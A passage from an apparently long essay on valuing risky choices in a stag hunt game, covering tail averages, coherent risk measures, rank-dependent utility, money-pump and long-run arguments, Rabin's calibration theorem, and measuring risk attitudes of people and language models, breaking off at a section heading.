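When a lottery has only a few possible payoffs, the tail average may need to include only part of the probability at the cut-off. At 50 percent the cut-off for stag is 4, and the worst half of the lottery consists of a 40 percent chance of nothing and only 10 of the 60 percentage points at 4. Its tail average is therefore (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 4)/0.5 = 0.8, compared with 2 for hare. Averaging all the payoffs at or below the cut-off would instead include the whole lottery and give 2.4, wrongly ranking stag above hare.

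Loizou (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players*, gives each player in a game a tail average with its own risk level. At a level of 100 percent the player is risk-neutral, and as the level falls towards zero the player becomes more risk-averse. Loizou uses a formula for losses that, written for payoffs, makes the tail average at level α the largest value of

t − (1/α)E[max(t − X, 0)]

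over all targets t. The expectation is the average shortfall from the target, the same quantity that defines second-order dominance. Since hare's average shortfall is no larger than stag's at any target, its tail average is at least as high at every level.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. For a valuation V, where higher is better, they amount to the following:

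- Monotonicity: if X never pays less than Y, then V(X) ≥ V(Y).
- Subadditivity of risk: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y), so combining two positions never creates extra risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to all payoffs adds the same amount to the value.

Value-at-Risk fails the second property. At the 45 percent level, one stag hunt scores 4. Two independent hunts pay 0 in total with probability 0.16, 4 with probability 0.48 and 8 with probability 0.36, so together they also score 4, but the property requires at least 8. Acerbi and Tasche argue that this matters for banking supervision. A regulator wants to know that a bank as a whole holds enough capital if each branch holds enough for its own risk, and Value-at-Risk cannot guarantee this.

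The tail average has all four properties. Their argument for subadditivity is easiest to see in a sample of trading days. On the days when the combined position does worst, each part does at least as well, on average, as on its own worst days. So the combined position's average over its worst days can't be lower than the sum of the parts' averages over their own worst days. At 40 percent, the tail average is 0 for one stag hunt but 2.4 for two independent hunts combined, because the chance that both fail is only 16 percent.

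Other valuations fail different properties. Mean minus variance is not monotone. Square-root utility violates translation invariance because the value it gives a lottery depends on wealth. The entropic measure with a negative β violates positive homogeneity, as the tenfold stag hunt showed, and also violates subadditivity when two lotteries always win or lose together. Mu and colleagues call it a canonical example of a coherent measure, but it does not satisfy all four properties, and they note that it is not positively homogeneous. It belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which favor diversification but need not be positively homogeneous.

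A valuation that fails homogeneity can still be reasonable. Someone willing to risk 10 dollars on a coin toss may reasonably refuse to risk 100,000 on the same terms, and a positively homogeneous valuation does not allow for that difference. The tail average also has a drawback, since it ignores everything above the cut-off. At 40 percent, stag scores 0 whether the payoff from a successful hunt is 4 or 4 million.

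Regulators have not settled on one measure. Wang (2021), in *Goodhart’s Law and Risk Optimization*, reports that the Basel IV banking rules replaced Value-at-Risk at 1 percent with the tail average of the worst 2.5 percent, while the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers used Value-at-Risk. The Swiss rules for insurers used the tail average. Value-at-Risk is easier to forecast and to check against past results, and small errors in the data usually affect it less. The tail average captures the size of extreme losses, but analysts must estimate it from the rarest outcomes. Value-at-Risk is easier to game, because a bank can take on risks of large losses that are just unlikely enough to fall beyond the cut-off.

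### Rank-dependent utility

Expected utility gives each outcome a weight equal to its probability, and the tail average ignores all but the worst outcomes. Rank-dependent utility allows for anything in between. The economist John Quiggin developed it in 1982, and Menahem Yaari later studied the case in which utility is linear in money. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the version that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational. With payoffs ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value is

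u(x₁) + r(P(X ≥ x₂))[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(X ≥ xₙ))[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a risk function r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. This function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is strictly convex, it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and Buchak calls the agent risk-avoidant.

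With r(p) = p² and u(x) = x, the two lotteries score as follows:

- stag: 0 + 0.6² × 4 = 1.44
- hare: 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 2.16

Under this risk function, a lottery's score is the average of the worse of two independent draws, because the chance that both draws reach a given payoff is the square of the chance that one does. The score gives the worse half of the outcomes a total weight of 0.75 and the better half 0.25, a ratio of three to one. Buchak suggests that a ratio of five to one is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

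The tail average is also a special case. For the worst 40 percent, r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.6 and then rises linearly to 1. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) identified which weights make a weighted average of ranked outcomes coherent. The essential condition is that a better outcome never gets more weight than an equally probable worse one. A convex r with linear utility satisfies this condition, so the score with r(p) = p² and linear utility is coherent.

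Rank-dependent utility can separate two reasons for avoiding risk. Suppose one hunter eats the catch and benefits less from each additional portion, with utility √x. A second hunter sells every portion at the same price and values each coin equally, but dislikes the spread of outcomes and uses r(p) = p². The first hunter values a chance p of receiving x, and otherwise nothing, at (p√x)² = p²x, and so does the second. Both therefore value stag at 1.44, and choices between a sure amount and a gamble of this kind can't distinguish them.

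Other choices can distinguish the two hunters. The first values hare at 2.38 and the second at 2.16. Hare guarantees 2 portions, and the square root function is nearly straight between 2 and 3, so the first hunter is almost risk-neutral over that range. The second discounts a 40 percent chance of an extra portion in the same way however many portions are already certain. Their values for stag also differ if each already has 100 portions. The first hunter then values stag at 2.39, nearly its mean, but the second still values it at 1.44.

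Under expected utility, an agent can dislike spread in a good only if each additional unit is worth less than the last. Rank-dependent utility removes this restriction, and the same agent can both value additional units less and dislike spread itself. With utility √x and probability weighting p², the certainty equivalent is 0.52 for stag and 2.15 for hare. An analyst who attributes all of a person's caution to the utility function may therefore misjudge how much that person values the good when there is no risk.

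The extra flexibility means that someone who uses this valuation, like the square-root agent, may choose differently depending on whether they consider gambles one at a time or together. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, two independent stag hunts are worth 1.44 each alone but 3.34 together. The valuation's weights also violate one of the axioms behind expected utility, so its defenders must explain why a rational agent may do without that axiom.

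### Weighting the worst and best cases

All the valuations so far need probabilities, but a player may have little idea what the other hunter will do. Maximin needs none, because it depends only on the worst payoff. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule that also takes account of the best payoff:

V = w × worst + (1 − w) × best,

where w, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. Stag scores 4(1 − w) and hare scores 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w. Hare is therefore better whenever w is above 1/3. With w = 1/2, stag scores 2 and hare 2.5.

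This rule has no threshold belief, so a player with w = 1/2 hunts hare whether the chance of help is 1 percent or 99 percent, as long as both of the other hunter's actions are possible. Some models make probabilities matter again by combining the extremes with the mean. In Michèle Cohen's 1992 model, the value of a lottery depends on its worst payoff, best payoff and expected utility. In 2007, Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant proposed a weighted average of the three for agents who do not fully trust their probabilities.

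Let a, b and c be the weights on the mean, the worst payoff and the best payoff, with a sum of 1. At a belief of 0.6 the means are equal, so hare is better whenever 2b > c. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, stag scores 2.32 and hare 2.42. At other beliefs the means differ, and the player switches to stag when the belief exceeds

0.6 + (2b − c)/(5a),

which is 0.625 for these weights. A small concern for the extremes moves the threshold only slightly.

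Such mixtures are additive over independent lotteries, because the mean, the worst payoff and the best payoff all belong to the family that Mu and colleagues identified. But their value can jump when a certain outcome becomes even slightly uncertain. If the other hunter is sure to help, stag is worth 4. With a one-in-a-million chance of failure, its value under the same mixture falls to about 3.6, because the worst payoff is now 0 and has a weight of 0.1. The entropic measure can also weight the worst case heavily, but its value changes smoothly as the probability of that case approaches zero.

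### Which valuation fits which question

The table lists the scores. Its last column shows the payoff a successful stag hunt would need for stag to score as high as hare, with the belief still at 0.6.

| Valuation | Stag | Hare | Stag payoff needed to match hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| Square-root utility (certainty equivalent) | 1.44 | 2.38 | 6.60 |
| Entropic measure, β = −0.1 | 2.20 | 2.39 | 4.37 |
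| Entropic measure, β = −1 | 0.89 | 2.29 | No amount |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | −1.44 | 2.16 | No amount |
| Value-at-Risk, 10 percent | 0 | 2 | No amount |
| Value-at-Risk, 45 percent | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Tail average, worst 40 percent | 0 | 2 | No amount |
| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | 1.44 | 2.16 | 6.00 |
| Maximin | 0 | 2 | No amount |
| Hurwicz criterion, w = 1/2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
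| Mean, worst and best (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.32 | 2.42 | 4.17 |

Hare is the better action in almost every row, but a prize of 5.50 would make some of these players switch to stag while others kept hunting hare. The choice of valuation therefore matters most when the riskier action has the higher mean.

Expected utility with a concave function suits cases where each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last, as with food or income, and where the analyst knows what the agent already has. The entropic measure is more suitable when wealth and other risks are unknown, or when several agents make separate decisions for one organisation. Its β must be scaled to the payoffs. For example, β = −1 produces strong risk aversion when payoffs run from 0 to 4, but is close to maximin when the same payoffs are expressed in cents, from 0 to 400.

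Mean minus variance is a convenient approximation for small risks and for payoffs that are roughly normally distributed. Before using it elsewhere, an analyst should check that no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). Games with a few discrete payoffs, such as the stag hunt, often fail this check.

Value-at-Risk is the loss a bank should expect to exceed only at a chosen frequency, such as one day in a hundred. To decide how much money to hold in reserve for such days, the bank needs the tail average, which accounts for how large the losses are. Neither measure is a good guide to the value of opportunities, because both ignore gains above the cut-off.

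Rank-dependent utility fits an agent who values each unit equally but still dislikes spread, or one whose choices between gambles don't match the value they place on sure amounts. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion suit an agent who can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities. An agent who has rough probabilities but doubts them can still use them by mixing either criterion with the mean.

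Any of these valuations can apply to payoffs in money. If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already include the player's dislike of risk, so an expected-utility player should use only the mean. Rank-dependent utility can also start from utilities, but only if they come from how the player values sure outcomes, because choices between lotteries already reflect the player's dislike of spread.

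## Testing whether the chosen risk attitude is rational

A valuation that predicts a player's choices well can still be a bad one to follow. To test whether it is, philosophers and economists look for situations in which someone using it would do badly by their own standards, for example by paying for something they could have had for free. When a hunter's belief is 0.6, their preference for hare over stag depends entirely on their attitude to risk, so these tests show whether that preference can be rational.

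### The independence axiom and the Allais choices

Independence is the most controversial of the axioms behind expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y. Independence requires the agent also to prefer a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance p of Y and otherwise Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. The rationale is that Z is the same in both options, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

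Every expected-utility agent satisfies the axiom, however concave its utility function is. The expected utility of the mixture of X and Z is p × EU(X) + (1 − p) × EU(Z), so the expected utilities of the two mixtures differ by p × [EU(X) − EU(Y)], which has the same sign as EU(X) − EU(Y). A hunter with square-root utility who chooses hare at a belief of 0.6 therefore passes the test.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that many people make and that no expected-utility agent can make. Mogensen presents them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

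| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People typically prefer B to A and C to D. But A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. An expected-utility agent who prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C.

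Rank-dependent utility allows the usual choices. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the risk function is r(p) = p², then A scores 0.990 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.012. The difference arises because ticket 100 counts more than nine times as much when all the other tickets win. Raising the chance of winning something from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199 to the weight on winning, but raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.0021.

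### Buchak's defence

Lara Buchak defends rank-dependent utility by arguing that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as whether it guarantees a million dollars. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three attitudes that combine in a preference: how much the agent values each outcome, how likely the agent thinks each state of the world is, and how much weight the agent gives to what happens in the worse states compared with the better ones. Expected utility theory includes only the first two.

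A common response is to keep expected utility and describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may feel worse than winning nothing after a long shot, so the two zeros in the table could have different utilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew showed how to do this for every rank-dependent agent, by treating the same payoff from different gambles as different outcomes. Buchak accepts that the method is consistent but objects that the new utilities have no clear meaning.

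In the hare lottery with r(p) = p², Pettigrew's method assigns a utility of 2.8 to the payoff of 2 and 1.2 to the payoff of 3. Their average is 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 2.16, the correct score, but the smaller catch now has the higher utility. Subtracting 2 from all the original utilities changes none of the hunter's preferences, yet the method then assigns 0 and 0.4, so the larger catch has the higher utility. The new utilities therefore can't measure how much the hunter likes each outcome.

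Pettigrew also argues that an agent's valuation of a gamble should be a good estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. Take two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. An expected-utility agent values each at 50, and an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak points out that this is a defect in a set of estimates, not proof that the agent will ever choose an option that is worse in every state. The argument therefore has force only for someone who already thinks that valuing a gamble means estimating its payoff.

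In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak discusses a different difficulty, raised by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. Gamble B isn't really safe, because a million dollars might not improve the winner's life. The function r(p) = p² can still account for the Allais choices. If each prize has a one-in-five chance of doing the winner no good, it still ranks B above A, by 0.640 to 0.634. But the explanation now depends on how the prizes affect the winner's life, which the table of gambles leaves out.

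### A money pump in the stag hunt

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, even though the agent prefers to make each one. To build one, suppose a successful stag hunt yields 5.50 and the hunter still believes the hunt will succeed with probability 0.6. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, stag scores 0.36 × 5.50 = 1.98 and hare scores 2.16, so the hunter prefers hare.

Now put a coin toss before the hunt. On heads, a patron gives the hunter 5.50 and cancels the hunt. On tails, the hunt goes ahead. Before the toss, the hunter compares two plans:

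- Stag on tails pays 5.50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and scores 0.8² × 5.50 = 3.52.
- Hare on tails pays 5.50 with probability 0.5, 3 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.3, and scores 2 + 0.7² × 1 + 0.5² × 2.50 = 3.12.

The hunter prefers stag before the coin toss but hare after the coin lands tails. A hunter who maximizes expected utility could not switch preferences like this, because both plans give the same payoff if the coin lands heads.

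*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on saving lives under uncertainty, describes how a trader can exploit such a reversal. Suppose the hunter starts with a contract to hunt hare on tails. Before the toss, the hunter pays 0.10 to exchange it for one to hunt stag. If the coin lands tails, the hunter pays another 0.10 to change back. The hunter then holds the original contract and is 0.20 poorer.

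This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A hunter who looks ahead will refuse the first trade, knowing that they would reverse it on tails. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts their own later choices and picks the best option now given those predictions.

Foresight creates a different weakness. Suppose a neighbour offers to bind the hunter to choosing stag on tails, for a fee of 0.30. Without the deal, the hunter expects to choose hare on tails, so the prospect scores 3.12. With the deal, it scores 3.52 − 0.30 = 3.22, so the hunter pays. Yet the hunter could have chosen stag on tails without the deal and been 0.30 better off whatever happened.

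Gustafsson writes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the usual way to defend independence is to argue that anyone who violates it would have to act against their own preference in some sequence of choices. Gustafsson's 2022 book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, extends this method to the other axioms. It offers money pumps in support of completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitivity (preferences never run in a circle), as well as independence. For continuity, which rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in probability can offset them, it offers only something close to a money pump.

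Rank-dependent agents can also reply by appealing to resolute choice. A resolute hunter adopts the best plan before the toss and carries it out. This hunter goes after stag on tails, pays nobody and gets the full value of the plan. Gustafsson answers that on tails the hunter prefers hare, so hunting stag means acting against that preference. If the hunter has come to prefer stag instead, the hunter no longer has the original preferences, so resolute choice is not a defense of them.

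The disagreement is about whether a possibility that did not happen can still matter. Gustafsson's pumps rest on the assumption that a rational agent may treat the choice on tails as if the toss had never happened. A resolute hunter denies this, because the patron's 5.50 was part of what made the plan worth adopting. This reply will seem reasonable to people who think a past plan can bind them and stubborn to others.

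Buchak originally argued that either sophisticated or resolute choice could be used to defend rank-dependent agents. The philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this for sophisticated choice, and the neighbour's offer shows why. Briggs also identifies a practical drawback. An expected-utility agent can work out the value of a hunt once and use that number in any larger decision. A rank-dependent agent can't, because how much the hunt contributes depends on what else might happen. Buchak maintains that these agents are rational over time but accepts that the theory has drawbacks.

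Valuations for agents who distrust their probabilities face a similar challenge. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a money pump against people who prefer known to unknown probabilities. It needs weaker assumptions than the usual pumps. In particular, it does not assume that agents expect to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

### Repeating the hunt

The money pumps don't work against concave expected utility, but another argument applies to both it and rank-dependent utility. People face risky choices all their lives, and independent risks tend to cancel out. Suppose a hunter can go after a stag worth 4, again with a 0.6 chance of help, or take a sure 2. The hunter faces this choice repeatedly, each time with a new partner who decides independently. The table gives the value of a whole series of stag hunts divided by the number of hunts.

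| Valuation | 1 hunt | 10 hunts | 100 hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Square-root utility | 1.44 | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 1.44 | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Entropic measure, β = −1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The square-root and rank-dependent hunters would both take the sure 2 over a single hunt, but both prefer ten hunts to a sure 20. The mean total payoff grows in proportion to the number of hunts, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. As hunts are added, the average payoff per hunt therefore settles near 2.4, and most valuations of it approach that figure.

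Thoma used this pattern to argue against Buchak that, if rational agents choose whole courses of action, rank-dependent utility leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility and so is not a real alternative to it. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, extends the argument to concave expected utility, where the alternative is maximising the mean, and then sets out the argument's limits.

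When two options have equal means, repetition never changes a risk-averse agent's ranking of them. In the stag hunt, at a belief of 0.6, the rank-dependent hunter values a hundred independent stag hunts at 229 and a hundred hare hunts at 237. The gap per hunt shrinks with repetition but never reaches zero, so the long-run argument gives no reason to be indifferent at the threshold belief.

Even when the means differ, an agent may need a very large number of repetitions to prefer the option with the higher mean. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people, which has a mean higher by 0.01. An agent with square-root utility needs more than 2,540 repetitions to prefer the series of gambles, and one with logarithmic utility needs about 5,060. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² needs about 320,000.

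The repetitions need not be identical, since a long series of other independent gambles can have the same effect on a single choice. But for any such series, some one-off decision has stakes high enough to outweigh it. Wilkinson's examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Thoma holds that a theory that differs from the standard one only at high stakes is not a real alternative. Wilkinson replies that choosing the right theory matters most in these decisions, which seems the better view if the theory is meant to guide action.

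The gambles must also be independent for repetition to make a hunter bolder, so the risk has to be spread over different people or over decisions that vary independently. Suppose the hunter meets the same partner a hundred times, and this partner either always hunts stag or never does. If the hunter assigns probability 0.6 to the partner always hunting stag, then hunting stag every time pays 400 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Both the square-root and the rank-dependent hunter value this series at 144, or 1.44 per hunt, the same as for a single hunt.

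### Samuelson's result and the CARA exception

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. A colleague had refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of an overall loss. But Samuelson proved that an expected-utility agent who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce must also refuse the series.

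The proof works backwards. Whatever has happened in the first 99 bets, the agent would rather not take the last one, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The result is compatible with the table because most concave utility functions do not meet the result's condition. An agent with square-root utility refuses the single bet only if their total wealth is below 112.50 dollars, so past winnings make them more willing to continue.

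CARA utility does meet the condition, because wealth never affects a CARA agent's choices. For independent bets X₁ to Xₙ, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[e^(−αX₁)] × … × E[e^(−αXₙ)]

Taking logarithms and dividing by −α shows that the entropic measure is additive, so an agent who declines each bet on its own also declines all of them together. With α = 0.005, one of Samuelson's bets is worth −1.65 dollars to the agent and a hundred are worth −165 dollars, so the agent would pay up to 165 dollars to avoid a package that almost everyone would want.

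*Risk-Averse AIs* notes that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have preferences that independent background risks never affect. When a CARA agent faces a series of independent choices, the best plan is to make the best choice each time. Sophisticated and resolute choice therefore agree, and the long-run argument does not apply. Mean minus variance and the mixture of mean, worst and best payoffs are also additive, so the argument does not apply to them either, but both violate the independence axiom.

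### Ignoring risk in moral choice

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues from the long run that people should usually ignore risk when trying to help others. In one example, an official can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000. Many people would choose the certain 400. But if a hundred agencies faced the same choice independently, nearly everyone would want them to take the risk, because doing so would save about 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 under the safe option, and would save fewer than the safe option with a probability of only about 1.8 percent.

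A preference about policies doesn't automatically settle a single choice, so Zhao offers two ways to connect them. One is resolute choice over a lifetime. The other is a form of rule consequentialism, on which each person should follow the rule that would give the best prospect if everyone followed it. If officials all choose safe options, they all consider the combined result worse.

An official might object that their choice won't affect what other agencies do, and that playing safe is still better in this one case. Zhao replies that the official is claiming an exemption that everyone else could claim too. Resolute choice also has the awkward consequence that a young person with many decisions ahead should take the gamble, while someone near the end of life may play safe in the same emergency. Zhao accepts this, and also that a single decision can have stakes large enough to outweigh the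 rest.

The argument excludes agents whose dislike of losses grows exponentially, as it does under CARA, and Zhao calls these agents extraordinarily risk-averse. One such agent would pay 66 cents to avoid an even chance of losing a dollar, and would rather lose 50 dollars for certain than face a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of losing 100. But that example depends on a very high α. The argument also excludes CARA agents with an α small enough to make them close to risk-neutral over ordinary stakes, and Zhao's description does not fit them.

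*On expected utility, part 2* argues for risk neutrality without relying on repeated gambles. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1 percent chance of saving everyone. The gamble raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1 to 1 percent, so all of them would want the rescuer to take it.

However, the option each person would want does not always have the higher total welfare. In an example of Mogensen's, two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 for certain. But if both people use r(p) = p², each values the toss at 2.75 and prefers to keep the 5. A moral argument for ignoring risk to the total therefore does not determine how much risk to impose on each person.

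### Many similar decision-makers

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, reaches risk neutrality in moral choice by a different argument. Under evidential decision theory, agents evaluate an option using the probabilities that hold given that they choose it, so their choice is itself evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory, they consider only what the choice causes.

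The universe may contain a great many agents who reason alike and face similar decisions. If so, choosing a gamble is evidence that many of them choose it too. An evidentialist who cares equally about everyone, wherever they are, must compare many copies of the gamble with many copies of the safe option, so the long-run argument applies even to a single choice.

With finitely many agents, the earlier exceptions still apply. Wilkinson compares saving one life for certain with a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. Under square-root utility, a thousand correlated decisions are enough to make the gamble better. With the risk function r(p) = p², it takes about 16,500, and agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) never come to prefer the gamble.

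If there are infinitely many such agents, as several leading cosmological theories imply, the exceptions for extreme risk attitudes disappear. Wilkinson compares the two infinite outcomes by adding up the value within an ever larger region of space and time. With probability 1, the option with the higher mean eventually has the larger total and keeps it as the region grows. Since its outcome is then certain to be better, even a very risk-averse agent must prefer it. When the means are equal, neither total stays larger, so the method does not rank the options.

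The argument assumes that value adds up across distant people, that agents who tend to choose alike outnumber those who tend to choose oppositely, and that the results of distant gambles are nearly independent. Wilkinson defends all three assumptions and leaves readers to decide whether to give up risk aversion or evidential decision theory. The argument does not apply to a hunter who cares only about their own catch, because distant hunters' catches do not matter to that hunter.

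### Rabin's calibration theorem

Concave expected utility has its own problem with small stakes. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility agent who is noticeably cautious about small bets at every level of wealth must be absurdly cautious about large ones.

Suppose an agent refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth. The 110 dollars above current wealth must then add no more utility than the 100 dollars below it. Because the utility function is concave, a further dollar at the top of this 210-dollar range adds at most 10/11 as much utility as one at the bottom. Each extra 210 dollars of wealth therefore cuts the utility of a further dollar by at least an eleventh.

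Let a dollar at current wealth be worth 1 unit of utility. The first 210 dollars of gains are worth at most 210 units, and each further 210 dollars are worth at most 10/11 as much as the 210 before. All possible gains together are therefore worth at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. The first 210 dollars of losses lower utility by at least 210 units, and each further 210 dollars lower it by at least 1.1 times as much as the 210 before. A loss of 1,680 dollars, which is eight such steps, lowers utility by at least 2,400 units. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or gaining any sum at all. Rabin's tighter calculation reduces this loss to 1,000 dollars, and for a CARA agent who is just indifferent to the small bet, the loss is about 760 dollars.

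A concave utility function over total wealth probably does not explain why people avoid small bets. Concavity strong enough to explain this could also make them refuse a coin toss that wins a billion dollars or loses $1,680, and few people would refuse that. This matters for experiments in which a stag hunt pays a few dollars, because any ordinary degree of concavity would make the players almost risk-neutral.

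Rank-dependent utility avoids the problem. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the worse outcome of a 50-50 bet gets three times the weight of the better one, so an agent refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 but will risk $1,680 for any gain above $5,040. This works only if the agent considers the bet in isolation. The small bet becomes acceptable when it is combined with enough other independent risks, as in the long-run argument.

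### The cost of each valuation

Each valuation fails at least one test or gives up something that many people want. The table assumes that repeated gambles are independent.

| Valuation | Satisfies independence | Effect of repetition | What its user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | None | Any preference between stag and hare at a belief of 0.6 |
| Square-root utility | Yes | Moves towards the mean | Caution about stakes that are small compared with wealth |
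| CARA (entropic measure) | Yes | None | Sensible choices at both small and very large stakes |
| Mean minus variance | No | None | The guarantee of never choosing a dominated lottery |
| Tail average | No | Moves towards the mean | Any interest in gains above the cut-off |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | No | Moves towards the mean | Either plans that survive later choices or the freedom to abandon them |
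| Mean, worst and best | No | None | Smooth changes in value as a rare outcome becomes impossible |

An agent who wants to satisfy independence and also to ignore unrelated risks can use only the mean or CARA.

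## Measuring and setting a player's risk attitude

After choosing a valuation such as CARA, an analyst still has to specify its parameter, α. In a stag hunt, a CARA player with a small α will hunt stag if the chance of help is slightly above 0.6, while one with a large α may need to be almost certain of help. The analyst can estimate α from the player's other choices. If the player is an AI system, its developer can also try to set α.

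### From a price list to a parameter

Researchers usually measure risk attitude with a price list, a series of choices in which one option gets steadily better. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury made such lists standard with an experiment published in 2002. Their list kept the payoffs fixed and changed the probabilities, as Neumann and Vogt's nine pairs of lotteries did. To find a certainty equivalent directly, the analyst keeps the lottery fixed and raises the sure amount.

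Suppose the lottery is an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and the sure amount rises in steps of 5 dollars. Someone who gambles rather than take 35 dollars, but prefers a sure 40, has a certainty equivalent between 35 and 40 dollars. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) gives the example of a CARA agent with α = 0.01, whose certainty equivalent is −100 log(0.5e^(−1) + 0.5), or about 38 dollars.

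A computer can quickly find α from a certainty equivalent by trial and error, though no simple formula gives it. A certainty equivalent of 40 dollars gives α = 0.0082, and one of 35 dollars gives α = 0.0128. α can also be estimated by hand, because the gap between the mean and the certainty equivalent is about α/2 times the variance. Here the gap is 12 and the variance is 2,500, so α is about 0.0096.

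Whether this is precise enough depends on the stakes of the game. If the stag hunt pays 4, 3, 2 or 0 dollars, the threshold belief is about 0.60 for every α in that range. If it pays 400, 300, 200 or 0 dollars, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.93, so the analyst needs a finer list.

### Four checks

A single pass through a list may reflect a slip or an accident of wording, so the analyst should vary several things:

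- Repetition: near the certainty equivalent, people often choose differently when they see the same question again. The analyst can repeat each question and look for the amount at which both options are equally popular. If the sure option does not become more popular as it improves, the answers do not identify a certainty equivalent.
- Rewording: the order of the options and the phrasing should not matter.
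- Size of stakes: with α = 0.01, an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing is worth 4.88 dollars, and an even chance of 10,000 or nothing is worth only 69. A person who would pay thousands for the second gamble does not have this α at every scale.
- Kind of good: someone may be cautious with money and bold with time. They may also simply have little use for more of one good, which can look like caution.

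Some language models pass the rewording check better than others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that models trained to reason were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described payoffs as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. The conversational models also chose differently when they had to infer the probabilities from past outcomes, which matters in games where players learn about each other by playing.

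### Why even odds are not enough

Many price lists use only even odds because a coin toss is easy to understand, but these lists reveal little about rare events. For a rank-dependent agent with linear utility, an even chance of a low payoff L or a high payoff G is worth L + r(0.5)(G − L). The agent's answers therefore depend only on r(0.5), however many such gambles the analyst offers. They don't reveal r(0.01) or r(0.99), which determine how the agent treats a rare prize or a rare disaster.

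The three agents in this table give the same answer to the coin toss.

| Agent | Value of an even chance of $100 | Value of a 1% chance of $10,000 | Most it would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $38 | $1 | $1,539 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p^1.4 | $38 | $16 | $28 |
| Linear utility, r(0.01) = 0.05, r(0.5) = 0.38, r(0.99) = 0.90 | $38 | $500 | $200 |

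Changing the stakes would distinguish the CARA agent from the other two, but only gambles with uneven odds can distinguish those two from each other. An analyst who cares about rare outcomes therefore has to offer both long shots and near-certainties. This applies to language models too, since *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that they may weight probabilities unevenly and give extra weight to losses, as people do.

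### A benchmark for language models

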